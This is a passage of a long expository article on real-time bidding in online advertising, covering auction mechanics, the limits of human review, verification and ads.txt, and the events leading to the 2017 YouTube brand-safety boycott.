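# Human roles in real-time advertising auctions and the 2017 YouTube brand-safety boycott

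## From signed orders to auctions lasting a tenth of a second (1994–2016)

Real-time bidding (RTB) is a way of selling online advertising in which software auctions each showing of an advertisement separately while the page or app that will carry it is loading. It is one form of programmatic advertising, the buying and selling of advertising space by software instead of by negotiated orders. Buyers used to agree with a named publication on where an advertisement would run. Under RTB, which came into wide use after 2009, they enter rules before a campaign starts and read reports once the advertisements have appeared.

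In February and March 2017 The Times of London reported that advertisements for household brands were appearing beside extremist videos on YouTube, and more than 250 companies suspended their spending with Google, which owns YouTube. The companies' buyers had not chosen those videos individually. Whether they could have done so depends partly on technology and partly on money, and both have their origins in how people bought advertising space on the web before software ran the sales.

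### What a signed order approved

*HotWired*, an online magazine, carried the first true banner advertisement, for the telephone company AT&T, on 27 October 1994. Only about 30 million people were on the web then (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2017, *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting*). An advertiser, or an agency acting for it, negotiated with a site's publisher to buy a number of impressions. An impression is one showing of one advertisement to one person. Prices were usually quoted as CPM, the cost of a thousand impressions. *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (Yuan, Wang and Zhao, 2013) calls these deals premium contracts and estimates that they made up more than 40 percent of display impressions before real-time bidding (RTB). The buyer relied on the site's reputation and on reported audience profiles. The publisher owed a penalty if it failed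 to deliver the promised impressions.

The parties set out such a deal in an insertion order. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade body, and the American Association of Advertising Agencies publish standard terms that the parties can attach to the order. Under version 3.0 of IAB's *Standard Terms and Conditions for Internet Advertising* (2010), each order specifies the type and amount of advertising, the price, the most the advertiser will spend, and the start and end dates. It may also include placement requirements. Changes to the order bind only when both sides approve them in writing. The seller must show the advertisement on the site named in the order unless the agency approves an exception in writing.

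An agency working for a car maker might have ordered 5 million impressions on a newspaper's motoring pages for March, at a CPM of $10 and a ceiling of $50,000. Somebody at the agency would have signed for the newspaper, section, dates and price. This is pre-approval, meaning that a person consents to a placement before the advertisement appears there.

The agency's signature did not approve individual articles. Most of the March articles had not been written when the agency signed, and the IAB terms leave editorial control with the publisher. An order could list subjects that the advertiser wanted to avoid (the terms mention pornography, violence, the use of firearms and obscene language), and the publisher then had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the advertisement away from them. The agency was mostly relying on the judgement of the newspaper's editors, which was reasonable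 when the buyer knew the newspaper.

### How networks loosened the approval

Publishers had more space than they could sell by contract. Ad networks, which Yuan and colleagues date from 1996, pooled this leftover space, known in the trade as remnant, from many sites and sold it. Their software either extracted keywords from each page to identify its subject or inferred a visitor's interests from browsing history, then matched the result against rules that advertisers had set beforehand. Advertisers mostly paid by the click or by the sale. Google entered the business in April 2003, when it bought Oingo and renamed its system AdSense.

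Many networks did run auctions, but on standing bids. An advertiser offered a price for a keyword and left the offer in place, and the network chose among the offers. The car maker's agency was already approving a description (such as "pages about family cars") and a price per click rather than specific sites. The network decided which sites met the description, and the agency might never have heard of them.

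The IAB terms put this loss into contract language. They make different promises about keeping an advertiser away from unwanted content, depending on who controls the page:

| Where the advertisement runs | What the seller undertakes | What the advertiser can get afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sites the seller owns or controls | Commercially reasonable efforts to respect the advertiser's list of unwanted content | Removal, plus replacement impressions or a credit |
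| Network sites that others own | To obtain promises from those sites' publishers that they will respect the list | Removal, plus replacement impressions or a credit |
| Pages that consist mainly of user-generated content | Commercially reasonable efforts to avoid content that breaks the site's own terms of use | A written complaint, after which the seller decides whether to remove the content |

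On a network site, the seller collects promises but does not undertake to check anything. On a page of user-generated content, the site's rules replace even the advertiser's own list. In both cases the advertiser's protection starts with a complaint, and if the complaint is about a listed subject, the seller must make reasonable efforts to correct the problem within 24 hours. This is after-the-fact oversight, which means finding and correcting bad placements once the advertisement has appeared.

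These are template terms, and a large advertiser could bargain for better ones, but they had broad industry backing. According to IAB's page on the terms, the previous version dated from 2002, and in April 2009 more than a hundred legal, finance, sales and buying leaders from media companies and agencies agreed to update it. By the time they finished, the industry had accepted that on much of the web the advertiser would find out afterwards, even without real-time auctions.

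### The exchanges arrive

By the mid-2000s there were too many ad networks. Yuan and colleagues describe advertisers who registered with several networks to find enough cheap impressions and then could not work out how to split their budgets, while some networks had impressions they could not sell. Ad exchanges, the marketplaces that run the auctions, connected the networks to one another. Early exchanges included Right Media, which Yahoo later bought, and DoubleClick, which Google later bought.

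Accounts differ on when the exchanges began selling impressions in real time. Wang and colleagues put it at around 2005, while the 2013 paper, by two of the same authors, dates RTB from 2009. ClickZ's *Google's Ad Exchange Opens for Business* supports the later date, reporting on 18 September 2009 that real-time bidding was a major feature of Google's new DoubleClick Ad Exchange and that Right Media, then the dominant exchange, did not offer it. The accounts probably define real-time selling differently. An exchange can award each impression to the best of the bids it already holds, but in RTB as the 2013 paper describes it, the exchange contacts the bidders about every impression and sends them details of the page and the visitor.

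ClickZ also noted that Google had automatically included in the exchange hundreds of thousands of AdSense publishers and of advertisers on AdWords, its self-service advertising product. A small advertiser could therefore join the new market without deciding to.

RTB grew quickly on Google's exchange and more slowly across the industry. Google (2011) reported that RTB rose from 8 percent of spending on the exchange in January 2010 to 68 percent in May 2011. Digiday's *Stat Spotlight* cited a Forrester Research estimate that RTB made up just 4 percent of all online advertising spending in 2010. AdMeld, which had a stake in the business, commissioned that estimate. The research firm eMarketer put RTB at 19 percent of American display spending by 2013, a narrower base than all online advertising.

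Exchanges and bidders also needed common data formats, so six companies started the OpenRTB project in November 2010. They first released a format for exchanging block lists that December, then one for the bids themselves in February 2011. OpenRTB became the industry standard. IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's technical arm, now maintains it, and its *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) was the current edition when the YouTube affair began.

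### One auction, step by step

When someone opens a news article on a phone, code on the loading page requests an advertisement for an empty slot. The request goes to an exchange, often through a supply-side platform, software that offers a publisher's ad space for sale.

The exchange writes a bid request, the message that describes the available impression to possible buyers. OpenRTB requires only two elements: an identifier for the request (`id`) and a description of at least one impression on offer (`imp`), including its format, such as banner or video. The rest is recommended or optional. `site` or `app` describes where the advertisement will appear, `device` describes the phone, and `user` describes the person holding it. `at` gives the pricing rule and `tmax` the deadline. The publisher can refuse categories of advertiser with `bcat` and particular advertisers, by their web domains,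 with `badv`.

The bid request states what the publisher refuses to accept, but an advertiser's list of refused publishers is kept in the buyer's own software. Any field missing from the request counts as unknown. IAB Tech Lab strongly recommends describing the site, but a request without that description is still valid. The logs that one Chinese bidding company released in 2014 include a column for cases in which the exchange had masked the page's address and the bidder saw only an anonymous code. A bidder can therefore buy space on a page it cannot identify.

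The exchange then sends the request to many bidders at once. Most are demand-side platforms (DSPs), software that bids on behalf of advertisers. A DSP may hold thousands of campaigns, each with campaign settings for budget, audience, price and placement that a person entered before the campaign started. The software first drops every campaign whose settings rule out the impression, for instance because the visitor is in the wrong country or the site is on the advertiser's blocklist, a list of places where it will not advertise.

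For the remaining campaigns, the DSP predicts how the visitor will respond. Commonly, a statistical model estimates the probability of a click from the visitor's history, the device, the time of day and the slot. This probability can depend heavily on the visitor. In the Chinese logs, one online retailer's advertisements drew clicks on as many as 30 percent of impressions when the visitor was tagged as shopping for clothes, shoes and bags, and on around 0.1 percent otherwise.

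The prediction turns into a price by multiplication. If the advertiser will pay up to $2 for a click and the model gives this visitor a 0.1 percent chance of clicking, the impression is worth

$2 × 0.001 = $0.002,

which is a CPM of $2. A visitor with a 0.3 percent chance justifies a CPM of $6. Real systems adjust the figure further, mainly to spread a budget over the day. Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, gives most of a book to that adjustment. The DSP compares its own campaigns, picks the best one and sends the exchange a bid.

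The exchange collects the bids and selects the winner. The default rule in OpenRTB 2.5 is "second price plus", which means the winner pays slightly more than the runner-up bid. If the bids are CPMs of $6.00, $4.00 and $2.50 and the increment is one cent, the first bidder wins and pays a CPM of $4.01. Under this rule a bidder has no reason to bid less than the impression is worth to it, because a lower bid could lose the auction but would not reduce the price it pays if it wins. In 2018 and 2019, display exchanges moved to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its full bid.

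Finally, the exchange notifies the winner, the advertisement's code goes to the phone, and the advertisement appears. A separate billing notice confirms that payment is due. The person holding the phone is the first person to see the advertisement and the article together.

### The deadline

The auction has to end before the reader loses patience with a blank ad slot. IAB Tech Lab defines `tmax` as the maximum time in milliseconds that the exchange allows for bids to arrive, "including Internet latency", so the time messages spend travelling counts towards the limit. Google follows the same rule. Its guide for bidders, *Real-time Bidding*, states that the auction excludes every response that arrives after the deadline, so a late bid loses even if it is the highest.

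Google requires 85 percent of a bidder's responses to arrive in time, according to its *Latency Restrictions and Peering*. It throttles bidders that cannot meet this requirement consistently, so repeated lateness also limits their access to later auctions.

For the early years the figure usually given is a tenth of a second. Wang and colleagues write that an auction usually takes less than 100 milliseconds. There is no standard division of that time, but a plausible one, with invented figures, looks like this:

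| Stage | Milliseconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The request travels from the exchange to the bidder | 20 | 20 |
| Lookup: the software reads the request, finds eligible campaigns and fetches what it holds on the visitor | 20 | 40 |
| Scoring: the model predicts the response and the software sets a price | 25 | 65 |
| Reply: the software writes the bid and sends it back | 25 | 90 |
| Margin for delays on the network | 10 | 100 |

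Travel takes close to half of the time. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so in 20 milliseconds it can travel at most some 4,000 kilometres, about the width of the United States, and routers add further delay. That is why Google advises bidders to put their servers near the places from which they can best reach its exchange, which it lists as Northern Virginia, the San Francisco Bay Area, Amsterdam and Singapore. Opening a new connection takes another round trip, as the trade publication PPC Land explains in a 2026 guide to latency, so bidders keep old connections open. They must also score every eligible campaign within the 25 milliseconds set aside for scoring, which limits how complex the model can be.

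Today's deadlines are often longer, and they vary widely. Google's documentation, updated in August 2025, gives a range of 80 to 1,000 milliseconds depending on the format and the type of auction. When Amazon Web Services launched a private network for bidding traffic in October 2025, it put most auctions at 200 to 300 milliseconds. Chartboost's *Network Information* gives a limit of 400 milliseconds for the mobile advertising company's exchange. CloudX's *OpenRTB Overview* gives a default of 1,400 milliseconds, measured from when the exchange sends the request. Even the CloudX default leaves no time for human judgment, since a person who needs five seconds to look at a page and form a view of it would take more than three times as long.

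### What the first measurements found

Most of what outsiders know about early RTB comes from researchers at University College London, who obtained data from working systems in 2013 and 2014.

Yuan and colleagues studied an exchange based in the UK. They recorded 12,965,119 auctions for 50 advertising slots on 16 websites between December 2012 and May 2013, and sampled 52,850,635 impressions from the advertisers' side. The exchange claimed to run second-price auctions, but in about 40 percent of the impressions the winner had paid exactly what it bid. These impressions made up 55.4 percent of the total cost.

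They argue that the soft floor was the cause. An ordinary floor is the price below which the publisher will not sell. A soft floor is set above it, and a winner whose bid falls between the two pays the full bid. With a floor of $1, a soft floor of $3, and bids of $2.50 and $1.50, the winner pays $2.50 instead of the roughly $1.50 due under the second-price rule. Advertisers sometimes did not know that soft floors existed.

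The percentages are uncertain because the logs did not record which rule applied, so the researchers counted an auction as first-price whenever the bid equalled the payment. The advertisers' sample was also not random, since the researchers started from conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) and traced back to the impressions before them. Whatever the exact share, people were setting bids under one rule while the exchange often charged them under another, and they could have discovered this only by going through their own logs.

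The same paper suggests how a rule that somebody enters once can keep acting after they have stopped paying attention to it. Winning bids on one slot peaked between six and eight in the morning, when many bidders were competing for few visitors, although visitors were more likely to buy in the evening. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that many advertisers had set their software to skip the night hours and then spend the daily budget as fast as possible, so it bid hard at dawn and ran out of money before the better hours. Caps on how often one person sees an advertisement raised a similar difficulty, because one campaign got its best conversion rate from people who had seen it six to ten times and another from people who had seen it two to five times, so a cap that suited one would have harmed the other. Both problems call for someone to review the settings regularly.

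The Chinese logs come from iPinYou, then China's largest DSP, which had run a public competition in bidding algorithms in 2013 and released the data in March 2014. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset*, describe the training portion: nine advertisers, 64.7 million bids and 15.4 million impressions won. iPinYou was thus winning just under 24 percent of the auctions it entered. The impressions produced 11,557 clicks, or one for roughly every 1,300 showings. (The company altered the prices before release, so they tell nothing reliable about real costs.)

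The iPinYou logs have no column for what a page was about. Each record's 24 columns include the time to the millisecond, the visitor's browser, region, city and interest tags, the size and position of the slot, the price, and the page's domain and address where the exchange had not masked them. iPinYou may well have known more than it released, and OpenRTB has an optional object for describing content. But the competition was about getting the most clicks and conversions out of a budget, and an algorithm could do that well without any information on whether a page would embarrass the advertiser. The report that comes back counts clicks and sales, so it would not show whether an ad had run on such a page.

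### What it would cost to look

Suppose now that the deadline disappeared and exchanges were willing to wait for a person. A CPM of $2 makes one impression cost $0.002. A reviewer who earns $15 an hour and looks at each page for five seconds costs

$15 × 5 ÷ 3,600 ≈ $0.021

per look, before any overhead. The check costs about ten times as much as the thing being checked. Put the other way round, $0.002 buys a little under half a second of the reviewer's time, and the CPM would have to reach about $21 before the look cost no more than the space.

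That calculation understates the cost of review, because it assumes one look for each impression bought. A person who approves placements before the bid also has to look at the auctions that the advertiser will lose. At iPinYou's win rate, each impression bought takes 4.2 looks, which raises the cost to nearly $0.09, about 44 times the price of the space. Reviewing only the 15.4 million impressions that iPinYou won would still take about 21,400 hours and $321,000 in wages, for space that would cost $31,000 at a CPM of $2.

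Volumes have grown since. Wang and colleagues cite a DSP called Turn that handled 2.5 million requests a second at its peak. Chartboost now lists an average of 150,000 a second for its exchange alone, or about 13 billion a day. PubMatic, one of the larger supply-side platforms, processes about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day, according to PPC Land's 2026 overview of RTB. Reviewing them all at five seconds each would take about 470 million people working eight-hour shifts. That estimate is too high, since exchanges send the same impression to many bidders and sometimes more than once to the same one. Will Doherty, a vice president at the DSP The Trade Desk, has complained of supply-side platforms sending the same traffic three times. If only one request in a hundred stood for a distinct impression, the job would still take 4.7 million reviewers.

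In April 2026 PubMatic began charging publishers $0.001 per thousand impressions for requests above a certain volume, so a cost of one millionth of a dollar per impression was large enough to bill for. The five-second look costs about 20,000 times as much.

By these sums, having a person approve every impression would cost too much at almost any realistic wage. Having a person check every page could still be affordable, because one check covers all the impressions the page carries. At the same wage and CPM, the cost of a five-second check falls to 1 percent of the cost of the space once the page has carried about 1,040 impressions, which a busy news article reaches quickly. Whether human review is affordable therefore depends on how many impressions each check covers, and on whether advertisers share the checks or each pay for their own.

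Sharing the cost of a human check across impressions works worst when a page is new, changes often or has few visitors, and a five-second look is no use for a video. Watching ten minutes of footage in full costs $2.50 at $15 an hour, the same as 1,250 impressions at a CPM of $2. For the reviewing cost to fall to 1 percent of what advertisers spend on the video, it has to carry 125,000 impressions.

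## What people still decided: settings, lists and verification (2009–2016)

People could not practically review every impression, so they made decisions that each covered many impressions, either before a campaign or after its advertisements had begun to run. Nobody at the advertiser, the agency or the exchange decided anything about a placement while its auction ran.

### What a person enters before a campaign

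In Chen's example from LinkedIn's advertising system, a person sets up a campaign by filling in a form with an audience (machine learning engineers), a budget of $1,000, start and end dates, and perhaps a limit of $2 per click. Software does the rest, including deciding which engineers see the advertisement.

DSPs extended this to the open web. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that an advertiser could set its targeting once instead of separately in each ad network. This also meant that if someone forgot to exclude a subject, the omission applied on every exchange the DSP used.

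Often the person did not choose the bid either. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2016), in *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising*, showed that under a widely used bidding method the cost per click and the win rate of iPinYou's campaigns swung heavily from hour to hour. They proposed that the advertiser state a target and leave the bids to a controller, a program that works much like a thermostat. At intervals the controller compares the actual cost per click with the target and updates a signal, φ. The software then multiplies every bid by e^φ. In the simpler of the two controllers they tested,

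new φ = old φ + γ × (target − actual),

where γ sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the target is $2 a click, γ is 0.4 and φ starts at zero. If clicks have been costing $2.50, φ becomes −0.2, which multiplies every bid by 0.82, and a bid at a CPM of $6.00 drops to $4.91. If the cost then falls to $2.10, φ becomes −0.24 and the bid $4.72. The more elaborate controller also took account of past errors and of how fast the error was changing. It held the target more accurately, and a commercial DSP put the system into use.

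The same paper uses these controllers to divide a budget among exchanges, moving money between them until no further move would bring more clicks. The person who typed "$2" then chooses neither the exchanges nor the sites. The money is spent on any page where clicks are cheap, whatever the page contains, unless somebody has written a rule against it.

Staff at the DSP also chose which bid requests to receive. Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* describes "pretargeting", in which a buyer tells the exchange what kinds of bid request to send, by time of day, language or region, and how many it can handle per second. Google says the requests include the page's address only "for branded sites", which sell under their own names.

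The advertisement was the only thing people could still approve completely. A bid on Google's exchange includes either a link to the advertisement or the ID of a copy that Google already hosts, so somebody has to finish the advertisement before the auction. The marketing department could check every word and picture, and the publisher could refuse an advertiser altogether. But neither could approve a particular advertisement on a particular page, because the pairing did not exist until the auction ended.

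### Lists, subjects and private deals

The agency mostly used lists to control where an advertisement ran. A blocklist lets in any site that nobody has thought to name, while an inclusion list keeps such sites out. The difference matters most for sites that are new or too small for anyone at the agency to have heard of.

An inclusion list comes closest to the old insertion order, since somebody has agreed to each site by name, and it is fairly cheap to make. If a reviewer earning $15 an hour spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 sites, the list costs $2,500, or 1.25 percent of the $200,000 that 100 million impressions cost at a CPM of $2. The bigger drawback is lost reach. Advertisers had come to the exchanges to find likely customers cheaply wherever they were browsing, and an advertiser with 1,000 approved sites gave up those browsing elsewhere.

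Advertisers could exclude subjects they wanted to avoid, but doing so reduced the audience they could reach. IAB's *Guidelines for the Conduct of Ad Verification* (2012), which the trade body drew up with the Media Rating Council (MRC), an organisation that audits advertising measurement, lists eleven kinds of content that an advertiser might want to avoid, including adult content, extreme violence, drugs and alcohol, hate and profanity, and politics and religion. The advertiser chose the categories, and a third-party verification company decided which pages belonged in them. The company was paid to classify pages and to report or block bad placements. The last category on the list is unmoderated user-generated content. Whether YouTube belonged there was open to argument, since it removed videos that broke its rules. An advertiser that excluded YouTube would also have lost a very large audience.

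Lists of excluded words were cruder. A car maker that excludes "crash" keeps its advertisements off reports of fatal accidents, but also off articles about crash-test results, which people read when choosing a car.

Private deals brought some negotiation back. A publisher could offer particular impressions to chosen buyers, usually with an agreed minimum price. OpenRTB 2.5 supports this with an optional object, `pmp`, where the exchange lists the identifiers of the deals that apply to an impression. The DSP then includes one of them in its bid. Software still handled each impression, but people at the agency and the publisher had already agreed who would buy from whom.

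British trade bodies tried to make such choices a contractual duty. In December 2013 the Digital Trading Standards Group, which represented advertisers, agencies, publishers and online advertising companies, issued six principles. According to ExchangeWire's *Increased scrutiny designed to yield trust (and bigger budgets)* (2013), the contract should record where the advertising should or should not appear, and the parties should use a certified verification tool, a schedule of sites agreed beforehand, or both. The Drum's *ABC becomes official verifier for online brand safety* (2014) attributed the urgency to the rise of programmatic trading, which meant that brands and their media buyers did not always know where their advertisements would go.

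Marketing Week's *66% of display ad industry is signed up to good practice principles* reported that 28 businesses had earned the scheme's seal, including Microsoft, Yahoo and Google's DoubleClick. To earn it, a company had an independent verifier examine its policies for reducing misplacement, according to IAB UK's factsheet *Minimising the risk of ad misplacement* (2017). The verifier checked whether the company had sensible rules but did not measure how many advertisements ended up in the wrong place, and the factsheet mentions no such measurement. IAB UK published the factsheet in February 2017, the month The Times began its reports.

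### Who did which job

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining brand safety*, divides the buyers' work among four parties. The advertiser writes the policy, the agency's trading desk enters it, the DSP applies it and verification companies supply the classifications. Adding the sellers gives roughly this picture for the years before 2017:

| Who | Before the auction | After the advertisement has run |
|---|---|---|
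| Advertiser | Sets the budget and the goal, approves the advertisement, names unwanted subjects | Reads summaries and decides whether to go on spending |
| Agency | Enters the campaign settings, keeps the lists, negotiates private deals | Reads placement reports, asks for credits, adds to the blocklist |
| DSP | Chooses which bid requests to receive, maintains the bidding software | Supplies the placement reports |
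| Exchange | Decides which publishers may sell, passes on their restrictions | Handles complaints and can remove a seller |
| Publisher | Controls the content, refuses unwanted advertisers | Takes down an advertisement or a page after a complaint |
| Verification company | Defines categories and classifies pages | Reports violations and reviews disputed ones |

A small advertiser without an agency did the work of the first two rows itself, or left it undone.

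To correct a campaign, people started with the placement report, which listed the sites where the advertisement ran and the impressions, clicks and cost for each. The sites that had cost the most were at the top. A page that had shown the advertisement 20 times at $2 per thousand impressions had cost four cents, so it was near the bottom. Someone had to open the page to find out what was on it.

If the agency found a bad placement, it could ask for the replacement impressions or credit that the IAB's standard terms allowed. Compensation for 1,000 impressions at a CPM of $2 was worth $2, however embarrassing the placement was. Adding the site to the blocklist was more useful because it prevented the next purchase. But the agency had to know about the site first, and it often learned about a site from a bad placement there.

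### How verification works, and where it misses

Twelve verification companies helped write the 2012 guidelines, including DoubleVerify and AdSafe Media, which later became Integral Ad Science. Large sellers of advertising, including Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Microsoft, also took part. Checking the content around an advertisement was only one of five services the guidelines covered. The other four checked whether the advertisement ran in the right country, in the right position on the page, away from competitors' advertisements and without fraud. Rijo points out that the guidelines never used the word "safety". They treated an advertisement beside hate speech as a breach of the order's terms, much like an advertisement shown in the wrong country.

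Verification companies score pages well before any auction, because an auction leaves no time to read them. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, fetches the page. Software searches the text for listed words and assigns the page to categories, usually with a level of risk, and the company stores the result. A page that the crawler has not reached has no score. This mostly affects new pages, and a news article may find many of its readers within hours. The buyer can refuse unscored pages and miss fresh news, or accept them without knowing what they contain. Google's DSP, Display & Video 360, now has an option to refuse pages that Integral Ad Science has not rated.

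Even a page the crawler reached might have looked different to a reader. The 2012 rules required crawlers to identify themselves as non-human. A company could send unannounced crawlers to a site that treated crawlers differently, but only in very small numbers, and it had to tell the seller before the campaign. These rules were fair to honest publishers, since a robot that loads advertisements can inflate impression counts. However, they also helped dishonest publishers recognize when they were being checked and show the crawler a more acceptable page.

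Scores also go out of date. The guidelines recommended rechecking a page at least once a month, and asked verification companies to disclose when the dates of their data differed materially from those of the campaign, for example by more than 15 days. A monthly check is enough for a page of tax advice, but a discussion forum or a newspaper's front page can change completely in an afternoon.

A verification company could score individual pages or whole sites, provided it disclosed which. A single score for a large newspaper's site is a poor guide to an individual article, such as a report of a beheading. The problem is worse on YouTube, because millions of unrelated people upload to one domain, and any score for youtube.com would apply to all their videos.

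Methods designed for text also failed on video. A keyword search of a video page covers the title, the description and perhaps the comments. The uploader writes the title and description, and can give a recruitment film a harmless title. Software has to analyse the pictures and sound, or a person has to watch the film, to establish what it contains. According to Rijo, the MRC did not finalise its requirements for analysing images, video and audio until September 2018.

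In pre-bid filtering, the DSP looks up the page's address in its stored copy of the scores when a bid request arrives, and declines to bid if the score breaks the advertiser's rules. OpenRTB has no standard field for a safety score, so the DSP has to hold the scores itself and rely on the address in the request. It cannot look up a score if the exchange has masked the address, and a false address gives it the score of the wrong page.

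Once the DSP has won the auction, the verification company can check the page again. It wraps the advertisement in a tag, a piece of code that runs on the reader's device and examines the actual page. If the page breaks the rules, the code can block the advertisement, replace it with a neutral image, or let it run and record the violation. Blocking protects the advertiser better, but it interrupts a sale that has already taken place. The guidelines therefore reserved it for cases with strong evidence, required the contract to mention it and recommended telling the seller each day what had been blocked. They also encouraged the industry to make the decision before delivery, as pre-bid filtering does.

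The tag cannot always read the page. Publishers often load advertisements inside an iframe, a page embedded in another page, and networks sometimes put one iframe inside another. Browsers stop code in an inner frame from reading an outer frame that comes from a different domain. The guidelines called for verification companies to publish their "see-through rate", the share of advertisements whose surroundings they could observe, and to report the rest as unclassified rather than assume the surroundings were bad. With a see-through rate of 80 percent, a report on 100 million impressions would list 20 million as unclassified.

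The guidelines did require people at the last step, the report. The verification company had to review early results before 20 percent of the expected impressions had run, and within five business days. In a campaign of 100 million impressions, nearly 20 million could appear before that first review. A person had to confirm any serious errors and all suspected fraud that the software found before the customer was told, mainly to weed out false alarms, which could make a seller lose business. The guidelines also accepted human sampling, but they did not require anybody to go through the pages that the software had passed.

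### False names and the ads.txt file

All of the lists depended on the bid request naming the site that was actually for sale, and often it named a different one. AdExchanger's *Domain Spoofing Be Gone* describes buyers who thought they were buying space on ESPN or The New York Times but got imposter sites. At times the fake supply could be much larger than the real supply. According to IAB's *Trustworthy Supply Chain* (2017), a sign of the fraud was that exchanges offered more impressions on well-known sites than anyone could explain.

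False site names were especially damaging to inclusion lists. An agency might spend weeks choosing 1,000 respectable sites, but a seller could get past the list by putting one of those sites' names in the bid request. The DSP had no independent way to check the name before bidding. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022), a study of how sites have abused the pooling of advertising space, states that no mechanism for such checks existed before 2017 and that the sale of fraudulent space was widespread.

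IAB Tech Lab (2017) announced a remedy on 17 May, and Richter and Levitte (2017), in *Ads.txt Specification Version 1.0*, set out the final version on 27 June. A publisher puts a plain text file called `ads.txt` at the root of its website, with one line for each company allowed to sell its space. One of the example lines reads:

`greenadexchange.com, 12345, DIRECT, d75815a79`

The fields are the exchange, the seller's account number there, the relationship (`DIRECT` if the publisher controls the account, `RESELLER` if another company does) and an optional code from a certification body. When a request from an exchange claims to offer space on the publisher's site, the DSP compares the account number in the request with its copy of the file. If the file lists that number for that exchange, the seller is genuine. If not, the DSP can decline the request. The check works because only someone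 with control of the website can post a file on it.

The specification has acknowledged gaps. If a site has no file, buyers can assume that no seller is unauthorised, so the protection depended on publishers publishing one. Version 1.0 did not cover mobile apps, although sellers also falsified app names. Unless the publisher specifies otherwise, buyers may keep a copy of the file for seven days before checking it again.

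Ads.txt confirms who may sell a site's advertising space but does not check the site's content, so an extremist site that lists its sellers honestly passes. It also would not have stopped the advertisements that The Times found in 2017, because those really did run on YouTube.

### How many misplacements to expect

The various ways of missing can be put into one formula:

misplacements = impressions × share of bad content × miss rate.

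The impressions are those the campaign would buy with no filter. The share of bad content is the fraction of them on pages or videos that the advertiser would refuse. The miss rate is the fraction of those that get past the lists and the verification company. Take 100 million impressions, of which 0.01 percent (one in 10,000) fall on bad content, and a filter that misses 10 percent:

100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.10 = 1,000.

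These inputs are invented, and researchers began to publish measured error rates only later. But the formula shows what each kind of effort achieves:

| Case | Share of bad content | Miss rate | Misplacements per 100 million impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.01% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Filter only | 0.01% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Cleaner selection of sites, no filter | 0.001% | 100% | 1,000 |
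| Cleaner selection and filter | 0.001% | 10% | 100 |
| Filter on a worse mix of sites | 0.1% | 10% | 10,000 |

An inclusion list that cuts the share of bad placements to a tenth reduces bad placements as much as a filter that catches nine in ten. To bring the expected number of bad placements below one with the original mix of sites, the filter could miss no more than one in 10,000.

Adding a second filter may help less than it seems. If a pre-bid filter misses 10 percent of 10,000 unsuitable placements, 1,000 get through. If a tag on the page independently misses 10 percent of those, only 100 remain, or 1 percent of the total. But if the tag relies on the same stored scores as the filter, a page wrongly scored as safe passes both, and the tag adds little except when the bid request gave a false address.

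For the same reason, the 1,000 misplacements would probably not be spread evenly. One video with a harmless title and no score could account for all of them. The advertiser would see one misplacement in 100,000, at a total cost of two dollars, but a person who went straight to that video might see the advertisement every time they loaded the page.

A stricter filter also refuses more harmless impressions. Suppose the filter wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless impressions. Of the 100 million, 99.99 million are harmless, so it refuses about 999,900 of them to stop 9,000 bad ones, or about 111 for each bad one. When bad content is this rare, most alarms are false even if the filter is quite accurate. This partly explains why the 2012 guidelines assigned human reviewers to alarms. It also explains why publishers, who lost the sales, did not always see verification as a service to them.

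### Google Preferred

YouTube also sold advertising on a selection of its channels in advance. It announced this programme, Google Preferred, on 30 April 2014 at Brandcast, its annual presentation to advertisers. The programme sorted the channels most popular with viewers aged 18 to 34, about the top 5 percent of content on the site, by subject into fourteen groups at first and twelve from 2015. An advertiser could buy space in one group and know roughly what kind of channel it would get.

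In the formula, Preferred reduced the share of bad content but not the miss rate. A channel with a large audience and steady advertising income had something to lose, so it was a safer choice than one opened the day before. Selecting such channels also spread the cost of watching each video over many impressions.

YouTube had stronger reasons for the programme than keeping advertisements away from offensive material. Marketers had complained that they could not easily reach its top channels, and YouTube could charge more for a limited supply of desirable space. Channels qualified by popularity, which does not directly measure what their videos contain. An advertiser was also approving a channel's future videos based on its past ones, as the car maker's agency had done with the motoring pages. But YouTube creators uploaded their videos directly, without an editor, and YouTube did not say until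 January 2018 that it would have people vet the videos in Preferred.

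## The Times investigation and the advertisers' withdrawal (February–April 2017)

Before February 2017, at least three news reports had described well-known brands' advertisements appearing beside terrorist or abusive material. None of them led to a general withdrawal by advertisers.

### Earlier warnings

Around 2015 a newspaper found advertisements for British brands on forums devoted to incest, bestiality and racism. One for the Royal Ascot horse races ran on a site where people discussed sex with animals. The Times (2017) later said that the site's frequent use of the word "horse" had probably attracted the advertisement.

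In 2016 the reports turned to terrorism. Fortune published Nasr's *Why Is a Trump Web Ad Next to an ISIS YouTube Video?* (2016) on 31 March. In May the Financial Times reported that Citigroup, IBM and Microsoft had advertised on the website of Muhammad Jibril Abdul Rahman, an Indonesian militant on the sanctions lists of the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. He sold the space through a Google service, according to the extract published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, as *Jihadist Website with Beheadings Profited from Google Ad Platform* (2016). SOFREP's *Jihadist Website is Profiting from U.S. Online Advertising* identifies the service as AdSense and puts the site's audience at 600,000 visitors a month. Sanctions lists are public, so checking the site's owner against them once would have covered every advertisement on the site, but only if he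 had registered under his own name.

That August, a committee of British MPs complained that Google, Facebook and Twitter were "consciously failing" to keep terrorists off their sites. Google told the committee that it had a team searching for extremist material by hand but would not disclose the team's size, according to AdExchanger's *J&J Is The Latest Brand To Yank Its Google Ad Spend*.

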